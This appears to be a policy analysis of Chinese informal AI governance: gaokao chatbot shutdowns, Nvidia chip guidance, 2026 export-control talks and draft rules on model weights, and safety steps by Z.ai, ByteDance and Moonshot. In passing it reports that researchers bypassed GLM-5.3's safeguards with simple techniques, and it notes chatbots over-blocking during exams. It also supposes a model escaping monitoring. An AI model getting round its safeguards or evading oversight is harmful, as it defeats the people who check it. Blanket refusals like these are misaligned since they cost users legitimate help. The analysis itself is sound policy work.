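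The firms turned up, but it is hard to tell how much they changed. Caixin Global's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026) reports that regulators summoned twelve platforms in March over the same kind of competition. Meituan was among them again, and so was Taobao's quick-delivery service, this time for adding merchants to promotions and changing their prices arbitrarily. *Beijing Watchdog Tells Alibaba, JD.Com, Other E-Commerce Giants to Fix 618 Campaign* (Lu, 2026) reports that Beijing's city regulator called in five platforms in June, including Douyin and JD.com, about their promotions for a shopping festival.

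The later complaints may have concerned different conduct, but the February demand was also vague. The regulator did not specify how large a discount counts as "cutthroat" competition, so a firm could cut its promotions a little and say it had complied.

### The exam shutdown

China's university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, largely decides which university a student can attend. About 13.4 million people took it in June 2025. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped recognising photographs during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised ordinary pictures but would not answer questions about photographed test papers. DeepSeek also had restrictions.

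The firms restricted their chatbots again during the 2026 exam. At 8.30 a.m. on the first day, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily outside an exam centre in Shenzhen sent Doubao a page from a mock exam. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed for the exam and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, it rejected the picture as non-compliant. After the exam began, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused to process the same page.

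The shutdown certainly happened, but nobody has published an order for it, and Ding names no agency. The firms may have received an order or a polite request, or they may have guessed what officials would want.

The best evidence that firms guess what the authorities want comes from May 2026, when a newspaper asked several of them about their plans for the gaokao. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports their answers. Doubao's customer service said Doubao would suspend photo-based problem-solving, although no official notice had arrived. Baidu had received no directive and made no commitment. An iFlytek representative had no instructions either but expected every large model to have some limits.

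In June 2021 an exam candidate in Hubei was caught using a homework app that searches for answers from a photograph, and that December regulators suspended such apps, according to Lee (2021), in *Chinese regulators suspend homework answer search apps*. Any developer with a photo function therefore had good reason to guess that a similar scandal could get its product suspended.

There is some evidence for a request as well. Before the 2026 exam, the education ministry, the CAC and the police held a conference on exam security and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating. On 29 May the state broadcaster reported that all the main AI platforms it had contacted would apply "special controls", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). A customer service agent might not know if the CAC had called the head office. In the Chinese version of the firms' answers, which China Daily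 republished, Doubao and Baidu both say they have *not yet* received a notice, which suggests they thought one might come.

Commentators have described the exam shutdowns in different ways. China.com.cn, a state-run site, praised the firms for technical "self-discipline". *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), by academics at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, called the 2025 shutdown voluntary but added that many people saw it as coordinated. In TMTPost's *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (2025), an unnamed industry insider called it "a governance decision" without saying who made the decision.

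Rival firms acted on the same day, but this does little to show that officials ordered them to, because everyone knows the exam date. Their apps also behaved differently, which would be odd if they were all following one detailed instruction. In 2026, the firms seem most likely to have anticipated what officials wanted, perhaps with a reminder. But they were repeating what they had done the year before, so their answers are weak evidence about how the practice began.

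If the firms did guess what officials wanted, they could do so because people in China know what exam cheating is and that the state strongly opposes it. A developer has much less information for guessing what officials want done about loss of control.

### Nvidia's chips

The chip cases are the best evidence that an instruction given in private can make firms give up something they badly want, but that evidence comes almost entirely from unnamed sources.

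In the summer of 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. Chinese authorities then sent firms notices discouraging its use, especially in government and security work, according to a Bloomberg report based on accounts from more than half a dozen people (carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The notices did not ban the chip outright. In some of them, the authorities asked firms why they were buying H20s over Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems in the H20s.

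Three people told the Financial Times that MIIT was among the agencies asking such questions of firms including Alibaba and ByteDance, and two of them said some firms planned to cut their orders as a result. A data centre operator said buying H20s had "kind of become a politically incorrect thing to do" (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*).

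In mid-September the CAC gave a much blunter instruction, telling ByteDance, Alibaba and others to end their tests and orders of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with suppliers. *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025), citing three people, reported that the companies told their suppliers to stop, apparently within the week. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) also cites people familiar with the matter, who would not be named because the decision was not public.

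The September instruction is fairly well established, because two news organisations gave similar accounts of it. Its scope was less clear at first. The Financial Times initially described the order as covering "all" of Nvidia's AI chips and then removed the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

Obeying was expensive, at least for the H20. Biden administration officials had estimated that without it, Chinese companies would pay three to six times as much to run advanced models. Firms did not lose their appetite for Nvidia's chips, and with the more powerful H200 officials kept changing their minds:

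- In January 2026 they called companies to meetings and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One person described this to Reuters as "basically a ban for now", according to The American Bazaar. Customs agents also heard that the chip was not allowed in.
- Later that month China approved more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, Reuters reported, as Edwards (2026), in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty*, relays.
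- In May Beijing had still not formally approved imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Firms that the United States had cleared to buy the chip had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, as Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported.
- In July officials planned to let the largest AI firms buy fewer than 200,000, for training only and only on public data, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026).

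The state could also stop H200 chips at the border, so informal guidance was not the only reason the firms held back from buying them.

### What officials can see

A telephone call from the CAC would very probably be enough to get the leading chatbots to stop answering a certain kind of question by the next morning. This would be valuable if Doubao turned out to be giving strangers working code for an attack on a power grid. The yearly exam shutdown gives firms practice at this kind of response. A call would not affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

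Informal guidance probably fits the publication of model weights better than any other decision a frontier developer makes. Publication happens at a definite moment, everyone can see it, and an official needs no technical training to ask a developer to wait. The exam shutdown and chip purchases are also easy to monitor. A reporter with a phone could check whether the shutdown was working, and chip orders are nearly as easy to follow because suppliers know about them and customs officers can open the boxes.

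An instruction to test a model properly before engineers use it is more like the instruction to avoid cutthroat competition, because the laboratory decides what "properly" means. It could run a short test, file a reassuring report and continue as before.

Officials could at least ask questions, as they did about the H20 chip. In an afternoon, they could draft a letter asking each leading developer whether it had tested its newest model for hacking ability, what it had found, and who in the company could stop a release.

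The answers would need checking, however. Before the September instruction, regulators summoned Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their chips compared with the ones Nvidia sold in China. The regulators concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better, one person told Wu and colleagues. Huawei and Cambricon stood to gain customers from that conclusion. A developer reporting on its own model's dangers has as strong an interest in the result, and would lean towards finding the model harmless.

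### Secrecy, over-compliance and evasion

Secrecy suits officials because it lets them change an instruction without admitting it. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND thought Beijing was using the uncertainty over chips to reserve customers for Huawei while still letting firms buy the H20s they needed. But secrecy is a serious drawback for safety, because laboratories can't learn from what the CAC tells their rivals if they never hear about it. And if China held back a dangerous model after a private call, other governments would have little reason to believe it had done so, or to show the same restraint.

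Firms that don't know exactly what officials want may also block too much. During the 2025 exam, Kimi refused every picture, whether or not it showed a test paper, and university students complained that they had lost their chatbots during their own finals. Firms can block too much under a published rule as well. Before China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect in July 2026, Doubao and Qwen moved to shut down their customisable agents, including those users had set up as tutors, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. After a warning about hacking, a cautious developer might have its model refuse all questions about software flaws, which would hurt the people who fix those flaws.

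Quiet evasion is harder to document. Officials had only asked firms to justify their H20 purchases, so those that planned to shrink their orders were not evading anything, but their response shows how much discretion a vague request leaves. Officials sometimes leave this discretion on purpose. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* reports that officials told companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, but where mainland engineers can use the chips over the network. A developer privately asked not to release a model could similarly keep it off the market and go on using it internally.

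## The 2026 talks on restricting advanced models, and the export rules that followed

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, people abroad can download them, so the state can treat publication as an export, and in 2026 it began to do so. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) first discussed limits privately with a few companies and later published draft rules, so outsiders can compare the rules with the talks.

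### The summer meetings

In June and early July, MOFCOM led meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the state planner also attended. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the meetings, which is based on three unnamed sources. The talks covered unreleased models, and two of the three sources said the talks covered both open and closed models.

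Only one of these people said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Reuters could not establish when the limits on access would take effect, if ever, or how they would work.

Officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is very good at finding software flaws. Keeping foreigners from using Qwen would not protect a Chinese power grid from Mythos. But the US government had also given Beijing an example of how a government can control a model when, in June, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

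Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing wanted a similar power. China had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or deciding who could use it, though officials could still telephone the developer.

By 21 July, according to the Financial Times, the talks had turned to export controls and included chipmakers. OODA Loop's summary of the report, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, describes the aim as keeping the West from acquiring advanced technology and star start-ups. The proposals could limit foreign access to training data and model weights, and restrict the production abroad of chips designed in China, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls could slow innovation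 and lose them users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

The talks did not stop the summer's most prominent open release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, and The Wire China reports that it led a widely watched coding ranking within a day. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reports that Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Moonshot may have attended the meetings, though Reuters did not name it among the companies there.

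### The October draft

On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

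Whether a company needs a licence depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In a published Q&A, a MOFCOM spokesperson explained how this would apply to different ways of offering a model abroad.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, a programming interface or online software | No export licence |
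| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |
| As a new open-source release | Near-automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed abroad in other ways | Ordinary licence |

The last three rows apply only to models that contain restricted technology. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain free of controls.

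For open-source releases, the spokesperson promised licences that would in effect let a company export as soon as it reports. These terms are generous, but they imply that publishing new weights can be an export that needs a licence. The filing requirement for chatbots doesn't clearly cover weights, so the draft gives officials a new opportunity to check releases, even if they plan to approve nearly all applicants.

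Since 16 October, while the ministry finishes the list, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party become its owner or controller. MOFCOM can require registration in other cases. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The information required by the notice does not include safety tests. The notice also specifies no penalty for failing to register, and the spokesperson said that exporters must judge for themselves whether they need to register.

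DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within six days of the notice, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Under the notice, companies submit information, but there is no step for an official to approve or reject it, so ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) overstates the registration by calling it an approval. The form is also poorly suited to open releases, because weights on a public website have no particular recipient or destination.

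The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so companies must register but do not yet need the new licences.

### Three tiers for open weights

Chinese lawyers had already discussed a much stricter system. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

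- Developers could release basic, general-purpose technology after a regulatory filing.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only in a limited way under strict control.

Huang Li, a scholar whose research is supported by a major state fund, proposes a negative list based on what models can do. It would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Her proposal is the closest of these to a limit aimed at frontier risk.

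The main argument for tiers is that developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them. Gu Lingyun of Peking University told the roundtable that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the weights go after people modify them and pass them on. Tiers would also leave most models unrestricted. Trivium China notes that many foreign users choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough for low-risk tasks, and those users would lose little if a few of the most capable models stayed closed.

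A senior engineer at Zhipu (now Z.ai) took the opposing view, telling Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest Chinese models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has better models. The engineer is right that hardly anyone can run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at home, but a criminal gang could rent the hardware for a few weeks and wouldn't need many copies to attack one hospital. The engineer's employer also has a stake in the question, because it publishes its models' weights.

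Another reason for openness, which Cheung and Wang describe, is that government offices, banks and the military can run open models offline on classified data. This is a good argument for giving those users the weights, but it doesn't require publishing them. A developer could give the weights to selected customers in China under contract, which is roughly what Chen's top tier would allow. A public release would be much harder to limit to China, because a single user could send the weights abroad.

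Developers also have a commercial objection. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (Z.ai), told an interviewer that open weights had made companies famous and brought them paying customers, and that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API if its models were closed. Under a strict middle tier, Z.ai would therefore have to pay for an assessment and might also lose foreign developers who had been waiting for the model, if its release were delayed by several months.

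I find the vagueness of Chen's categories more troubling than their strictness.

A "strategic" model could be one that might help someone attack a power grid, or one that gives China a lead over the United States. Officials would have to test models to find the first kind, but they could identify the second from sales figures. Huang's list avoids this ambiguity, though someone would still have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much.

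### Misuse or rivalry?

The talks and the draft share the same ambiguity. Most of the proposals reported from the talks were about ownership. Penalties for leaks, limits on training data and closer scrutiny of acquisitions would all keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, regardless of how safe it was.

The idea of restricting who may fund start-ups fits with other controls on foreign deals. In April the state planner had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology and data. The October notice applies when a foreign party takes over a listed technology. A limit on funding would go further, because it could also cover an investor who owns 5% of a company and has no control over it. It could also make it easier for state funds to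 insist on safety clauses, but nobody at the talks is reported to have suggested it for that reason. No published rule has followed.

The draft puts more emphasis on misuse. The table pairs some of the AI-related items with the concern each seems to fit best. The items are among those singled out by the ministry, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

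| Technology | Proposed status | Likely concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Misuse |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Misuse, perhaps also a lead in cyber operations |
| Models trained on China's core data | Prohibited | Leaks of sensitive data |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Exposure of sensitive systems |
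| Designs for 2.5D and 3D AI chips | Restricted | Loss of technology to rivals |

An industry researcher told Global Times that the draft prohibits "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. These labels sound like Chen's tiers, but in Wallstreetcn's account, "core" describes the data used to train the model. If so, the ban could cover a weak model trained on state secrets but might not cover a very capable one trained on public data.

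The malware item is good evidence that officials care about misuse, because the draft would prohibit that technology outright but only restrict the chip designs. The spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use such tools against critical infrastructure, which could harm other countries as well as China. The spokesperson also spoke of keeping AI under human control, but no item in the table targets a model that might evade its operators. None targets help with biological weapons either, although the biomedicine part of the draft would ban exports of some pathogen technology.

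The treatment of open source doesn't fit either concern. Criminals are far more likely to download free weights than to license a model from Alibaba, and rival laboratories can download them just as easily. Yet a new open release gets a near-automatic licence, while a developer that installs the same model for a named foreign customer may need an ordinary one. Most plausibly, Beijing wants Chinese models to spread and accepts some risk to achieve this. The spokesperson suggested as much by promising to support open-source innovation.

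### Has Beijing made up its mind?

Writing in August, before the draft appeared, Cheung and Wang saw China converging on tiered rules. They considered openness a calculated strategy that helps Chinese chipmakers, wins influence in poorer countries and makes up for a shortage of computing power. They expected tiered rules to handle the remaining risks. They acknowledged that mostly legal scholars were discussing the idea, though the state broadcaster's commentary account had begun explaining it to a general audience.

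In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who edits DigiChina, thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He pointed out that Chinese officials, including Xi in his July speech, routinely insisted on both. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead the government to stop open-weight releases, because it already monitored the Chinese internet so heavily. He thought a more likely trigger was a cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen. Even then, he thought officials might only require filtered training data or better refusals and still allow developers to release the weights.

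Webster also suggests that Chinese officials may feel they have time. American models are usually estimated to be about six months ahead, so new dangers should appear in them first, and Beijing could then block the next open release. This plan depends on someone noticing the danger within six months. If American developers took a year to discover that a certain kind of model could escape monitoring, the Chinese equivalents might already be on thousands of computers.

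Webster infers from the release of Kimi K3 and other recent models that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. They could have stopped the releases, but their decision not to is much weaker evidence if nobody had measured the risk. An American and British government analysis that Webster cites found that leading Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, and that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. Chinese regulators may have known this before 27 July, but no rule required Moonshot to tell them.

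The draft sorts technologies into prohibited, restricted and free, much as Cheung and Wang expected. But Chen's middle tier would require a security assessment for frontier models, whereas the draft offers their developers a licence almost on request. That fits Webster's reading better, since a government that had decided to review open weights would be unlikely to promise approval in advance. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was allowing the outflow to continue while making clear that it could stop it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) also said that the rules were not the end of open weights.

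### From export licence to safety review

Suppose the draft takes effect unchanged, and a laboratory wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The laboratory would first decide whether its model contains restricted technology. AI that helps find vulnerabilities is on the list, so an honest laboratory would probably apply for the open-source licence. It would get the licence almost at once and upload the weights. MOFCOM would have a record of the release but would know little more about how dangerous the model is.

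Officials might instead decide that the model falls under the ban on AI that generates malicious code, in which case they presumably could not license it. The ministry's public explanation does not make clear whether the ban covers general-purpose models or only specialised hacking tools. A ban limited to hacking tools would not cover the laboratory's model, but a broader one would cover most of the models that China wants the world to use, because almost any good coding model can write some malware.

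A capability threshold would solve this. Most of the proposed items already have technical indicators, according to the spokesperson, and MOFCOM promises to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. For hacking, the indicator could be a model's score in attacks on a practice network. Only models above the threshold would have to wait for a decision, while the rest would keep the automatic licence.

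MOFCOM can't run that test itself, but it could send the model to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Either would need the weights before publication and enough time to test them. Moonshot waited eleven days after launching Kimi K3 to publish its weights, and Z.ai later released a model in stages too, so a short wait would not be a completely new burden.

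The rules would have to stop relying on self-assessment, at least for the largest developers. As long as exporters judge for themselves whether the rules apply, a laboratory that never tests whether its model can hack can truthfully say it knows of no restricted ability. Requiring every developer of a very large model to submit test results, whatever it believed about the model, would remove this incentive not to test.

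Officials would also need grounds to refuse a licence, and the ministry has already supplied them by warning that malicious actors could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. But officials lack an incentive to refuse a popular model on those grounds. MOFCOM is responsible for trade, companies have already warned it about losing users, and it has promised quick licences for open source. An official who held up the next Kimi would have to explain the delay to the company and perhaps to its home city, but would get no credit for preventing an attack. A written threshold would help here too, since the official could cite a number to justify the decision.

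A licence would still do nothing about a model that escaped its operators' control inside the laboratory, or one that criminals used within China. If a licence were refused, the developer could still sell the model to foreigners as a monitored online service, because the draft exempts online access.

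## Safety steps without a published order: Z.ai and ByteDance

Z.ai finished its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, two months before the draft export rules came out. It could have published the weights at once but held them back for two weeks, saying the model was unusually good at hacking. In October ByteDance set up a department for AI safety, and Moonshot said it had deliberately made a new Kimi model worse at hacking. No published order required any of these steps. Officials may have asked for them privately, or the companies may have had their own reasons.

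### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. The company built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with much more training on practical tasks. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The table gives some of the model's results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
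| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

The improvement was partly intentional. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the company had not intended the model to get so much better at exploiting the flaws it found.

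Z.ai ran these tests itself, but outsiders later got similar results. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

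Z.ai said that selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings before the full release. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists the organisations that had already worked with Z.ai on testing it: Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and five Chinese security firms. Some of these testers had ties to Z.ai, since Tsinghua researchers founded the company and Tencent owns shares in it. Their tests found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. These results help the software's maintainers and show how well the model can hack, but they don't show how hard it would be for a criminal to misuse it.

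Reports differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the wait. Axios reports that only selected partners had access, while The Batch's article, written before the weights came out, lists subscriptions and prices for the API. In the same period, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

The full weights came out on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. The clearest change was to the licence. GLM-5.2 had a standard open-source licence with hardly any conditions. Under the new licence, an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion needs a security review to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This rule covers the largest cloud companies, which are not the users most likely to carry out a cyberattack on a hospital, and it may also be meant to stop them from reselling the model freely.

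Z.ai had also said it would use the two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls. If it did, they were still easy to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and keeps its own weights private, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But Z.ai itself acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

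### Why did Z.ai wait?

A private instruction is possible. Z.ai had attended the commerce ministry's summer meetings about restricting advanced models, and an official could easily have asked it to delay. But nobody has reported such a request, and Z.ai announced the length of the wait at the start. An official who wanted to know whether the weights were safe to publish would probably not have agreed to a release date before seeing any results. (An official who only wanted to be seen doing something might have.)

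Z.ai could also have been preparing for rules. Sheehan and Singer had read a 2025 standards roadmap as a sign of growing official concern about the abuse of open models, and by late July 2026 the press was reporting talks on export controls. A developer that publishes its weights has good reason to show, before any rules arrive, that it can handle a dangerous model responsibly.

Z.ai also had to consider American officials. The United States had already blacklisted the company, and according to Axios the Trump administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models. Five weeks before the GLM-5.3 announcement, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". If Z.ai was trying to impress the Americans, better safeguards would have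 helped more than a delay. In September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model, and Anthropic's researchers could still bypass its safeguards.

The wait was good publicity, because a company that says its model is too dangerous to publish for two weeks also implies that the model is very good. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai launched a service that scans code for flaws and a website listing the flaws its models had found. Z.ai gave up little for the publicity, since it waited only three days longer than Moonshot had with Kimi K3.

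The remaining possible explanation is that the staff themselves were concerned. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a Wired article, quotes the company on the model's "clear dual-use risks", meaning that it could help attackers as well as defenders. Engineers who believed this might have wanted to give defenders two weeks to find and fix flaws first, which would make sense even if the weights didn't change. But two weeks is a short time to fix more than two thousand flaws and get the repairs onto people's computers.

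Z.ai may have delayed because it expected rules and wanted publicity. Together, these motives seem enough to explain a delay that had so little downside for Z.ai. Real concern about safety among the staff may also have contributed, but that explanation would be more convincing if the tests could have led Z.ai to keep the weights private, and nothing Z.ai published suggests that they could.

### ByteDance's safety department

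On 13 October 2026 the state-backed newspaper The Paper reported that, according to an internal email, ByteDance's model development lab, Seed, was setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and preparedness means getting ready for dangerous abilities before they appear.

Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Its first members come from Seed's Responsible AI team and its chat team, so the change is partly a reorganisation. The department will train and test models for safety, monitor risks, and write specifications for how models should behave. It will also work on keeping agents within the limits their users set, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear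 risks.

The day after The Paper's report, Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the team computing power comparable to what the teams building its frontier models have, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). If ByteDance keeps this promise, it will take on a large expense and give up much more than Z.ai did by waiting two weeks.

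ByteDance had created another department with "safety" in its name in August. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that it grew out of a data team and that its work includes finding, cleaning and generating training data. The department sits beside Seed in the company's structure, and its reported tasks have little to do with frontier risk.

ByteDance's new department doesn't look much like something the CAC would order, although the company set up its content security committee on official instructions in 2020 and attended the summer meetings with the commerce ministry. The department's remit resembles those of safety teams at American labs, and OpenAI has used the word "preparedness" for this kind of work for years. No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test for biological weapons, and an official who wanted better oversight would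 be unlikely to ask for jobs in California.

Seed's recruitment post gave a commercial reason, saying that safety and alignment would determine whether models can be deployed at scale. This is plausible for a company that wants customers to let its agents act on their files and accounts, and foreign customers in particular may want evidence that the agents obey. Seed also competes for researchers, some of whom probably care about safety or wouldn't join a team that struggled to get computing power. It is unclear from the reported structure whether Yan could stop a release. Wu is responsible for building the models, so a safety chief who reports to Wu may be overruled shortly before a launch.

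### A weaker hacker

Moonshot went further than Z.ai or ByteDance in changing the model itself. On 24 October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and simulated training tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

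K3.1 Pro is still a better hacker than its predecessor, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined that model around its release in July. The Batch reports that K3 never managed to run code of its choice on a target, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average with their safeguards off. (Z.ai's table gives K3 32.2% on the same benchmark because a model also earns credit for getting part of the way.)

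So Moonshot had room to improve the model's hacking ability while staying behind the leaders. It says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier depends on other companies' models, so if a rival releases one that is far better at hacking, Moonshot could publish a more dangerous Kimi than today's and still meet this aim.

The announcement came eight days after the commerce ministry's draft, which would restrict AI that helps find vulnerabilities. The draft can hardly have caused the change, because a company has to filter data before training, and a model this large takes more than eight days to train. The summer's talks came early enough to have done so. Moonshot may have wanted its next model to fall outside whatever restrictions the ministry adopted. It was also preparing to list in Hong Kong, where investors would not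 welcome a fight with regulators or news of a cyberattack by Kimi.

Even so, Moonshot accepted lower scores on a kind of test that Z.ai had just used to advertise its model. That is better evidence of real concern than a short delay, although only Moonshot has measured the drop.

### The promises of December 2024

The three companies' steps resemble those that seventeen Chinese firms, including Z.ai, promised in the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the firms promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data, secure their software and hardware, allow outside oversight, and do research on frontier safety, especially for agents.

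The commitments are voluntary, but they give the state mild influence over the signatories. The alliance works closely with MIIT's think tank CAICT, which asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. Signatories faced no penalty for ignoring the request. CAICT also pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's equivalent, and encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods.

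The evidence on whether firms kept these promises is patchy. Z.ai had security specialists test GLM-5.3, which fits the promise of rigorous testing. The record on safety teams looks worse. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, citing The Paper, calls Seed's department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. If that is right, no signatory with a frontier lab had set up a separate department in almost two years. They may have had smaller teams inside other departments, which would satisfy the wording of the promise.

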